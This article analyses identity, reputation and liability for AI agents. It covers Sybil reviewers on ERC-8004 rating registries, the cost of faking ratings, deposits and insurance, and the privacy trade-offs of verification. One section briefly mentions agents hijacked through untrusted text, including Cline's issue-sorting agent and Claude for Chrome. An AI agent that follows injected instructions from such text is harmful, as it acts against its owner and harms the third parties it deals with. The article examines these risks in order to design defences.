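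Agents are harder to count than people because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, an agent has no body to identify it and copying one costs almost nothing. The paper suggests relying on a statement from the operator or on collateral. Reid and colleagues propose giving each person at most one root credential and linking all their agents to it. They cite researchers who could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. With such links, a rating system could count each person once, however many agents they ran.

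Much of the technology for verifying an agent's identity already exists. Verifiable credentials let an agent present claims that an issuer has signed, and Web Bot Auth lets it identify itself when it visits a website. But Reid and colleagues say agents lack a widely trusted issuer like the one websites have in Let's Encrypt. A credential is also hard to withdraw if nobody knows who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly solve this problem, but they are poorly suited to long-running agents. Payment companies have moved faster because they already have customers and rules. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let Australian merchants and banks see that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder.

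### Buying, farming and abandoning a reputation

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents and their ratings on public blockchains, shows the effects of cheap identities. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. An update to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that by 1 September 2026 there were 530,266 registrations, and 21,872 addresses had submitted 505,567 ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the records on three blockchains up to May 2026.

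| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This test might also flag honest customers of the same exchange, so the shares of reviewers flagged could be too high. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, posting the same scores with the same labels, which honest customers are unlikely to do.

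The standard allows ratings of almost any size, and its summary function averages them. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Using the median would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that one extra score of 100 would lift the typical agent's average to 90. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task. Requiring proof of payment would help, though an operator could pay its own agents and get the money back.

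A high enough cost per identity limits such attacks. Suppose a dishonest seller can take $1,000 from a buyer once 20 reviewers have praised the seller. On Ethereum, the 20 ratings cost $1.10. A fee of more than $50 per identity would make the attack unprofitable, unless the same reviewers could go on to praise other sellers. A refundable deposit of $50 is a much weaker deterrent. Locking up 20 such deposits for a month costs about $4 at 5% annual interest, so they deter the seller only if someone is likely to detect the fake reviewers and confiscate the deposits.

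A seller can also earn good ratings honestly and then use them to cheat. If a good record is worth an extra $10 a deal and takes 60 deals to rebuild, abandoning it costs $600. The seller would therefore profit from cheating on a deal if doing so gained it $1,000, and it could then return under a new name. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so a manipulator could buy one with a good record.

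Buyers can respond by limiting how much they risk on any one seller. *AgentValve* (2026) builds this into payments by having agents limit how much money they trust each other with. If honest agents have extended $300 of trust to a group, a manipulator in that group who invents a thousand more members still puts no more than $300 at risk. A global score does not limit losses this way, because a buyer may stake any amount on it.

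### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

All these penalties work only if whoever decides to cheat also bears the loss. A hijacker cheats through an agent whose deposit, reputation and verified identity belong to someone else. The agent's credentials remain valid, and a good reputation makes it more attractive to hijack. Reid and colleagues note that an attacker can also carry out a Sybil attack by taking over existing agents, which avoids the cost of creating identities.

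If nobody can find the hijacker, penalizing someone who could have prevented the hijack can still do some good. Suppose an owner can spend $200 a year on isolating an agent from untrusted text, which cuts the yearly chance of a hijack from 4% to 1%. A hijack would cost other people $10,000, so the precaution saves them $300 a year on average, but the owner has no financial reason to pay for it unless they are liable. An owner liable for the full $10,000 would pay for the precaution, but one with only $5,000 to lose would not, because it would save them just $150 a year on average.

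An agent's owner isn't always the right person to penalise, because someone else may have been better able to prevent the attack. Cline's developers chose the permissions of the agent that sorted their problem reports, so they could have prevented its hijacking. But Anthropic, not the users of Claude for Chrome, could have made it check whether a click was real. LiteLLM's supplier was also better placed to prevent the harm from the compromised version than most of the people who downloaded it. To establish where an attack entered, Reid and colleagues propose that organisations sign records of their agents' actions and keep them in a shared log that nobody can secretly alter.

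Under strict liability, the responsible party pays whenever harm occurs, while under a fault rule it pays only if it took too little care. A fault rule spares careful owners, but a court must decide which precautions were reasonable, which is difficult while attackers keep defeating published defences. Polinsky and Shavell add that people who escape liability by being careful tend to do too much of a risky activity. An owner who isolates every agent properly might still run a thousand when ten would be enough, because other people bear the remaining risk.

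### Privacy and barriers to entry

Linking every agent to a verified person would let businesses connect purchases that the person might prefer to keep separate, such as medicines and political books. An identity issuer could keep the name secret and confirm only that a real person is responsible, but businesses can still combine their records if the agent shows the same identifier everywhere. Using a different identifier in each marketplace prevents this, but it also lets a cheat expelled from one marketplace start again in the next unless the issuer intervenes.

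Deposits and insurance keep out some people who would never have cheated. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that such requirements can make people more careful but may exclude those with few assets. Insurance lets them take part for a smaller payment. It encourages them to be careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, but weakens their incentive if the insurer can't. For example, an insurer could inspect an agent's permissions but might not notice that the agent's owner approves every request without reading it.

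Identity requirements also favour large companies. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, while people who host their own have no comparable issuer. Making deposits proportional to what an agent could gain by cheating would at least lower the financial barrier. With a 20% chance of detection, a seller that could gain at most $10 from cheating would need a deposit of just over $50 instead of $5,000.
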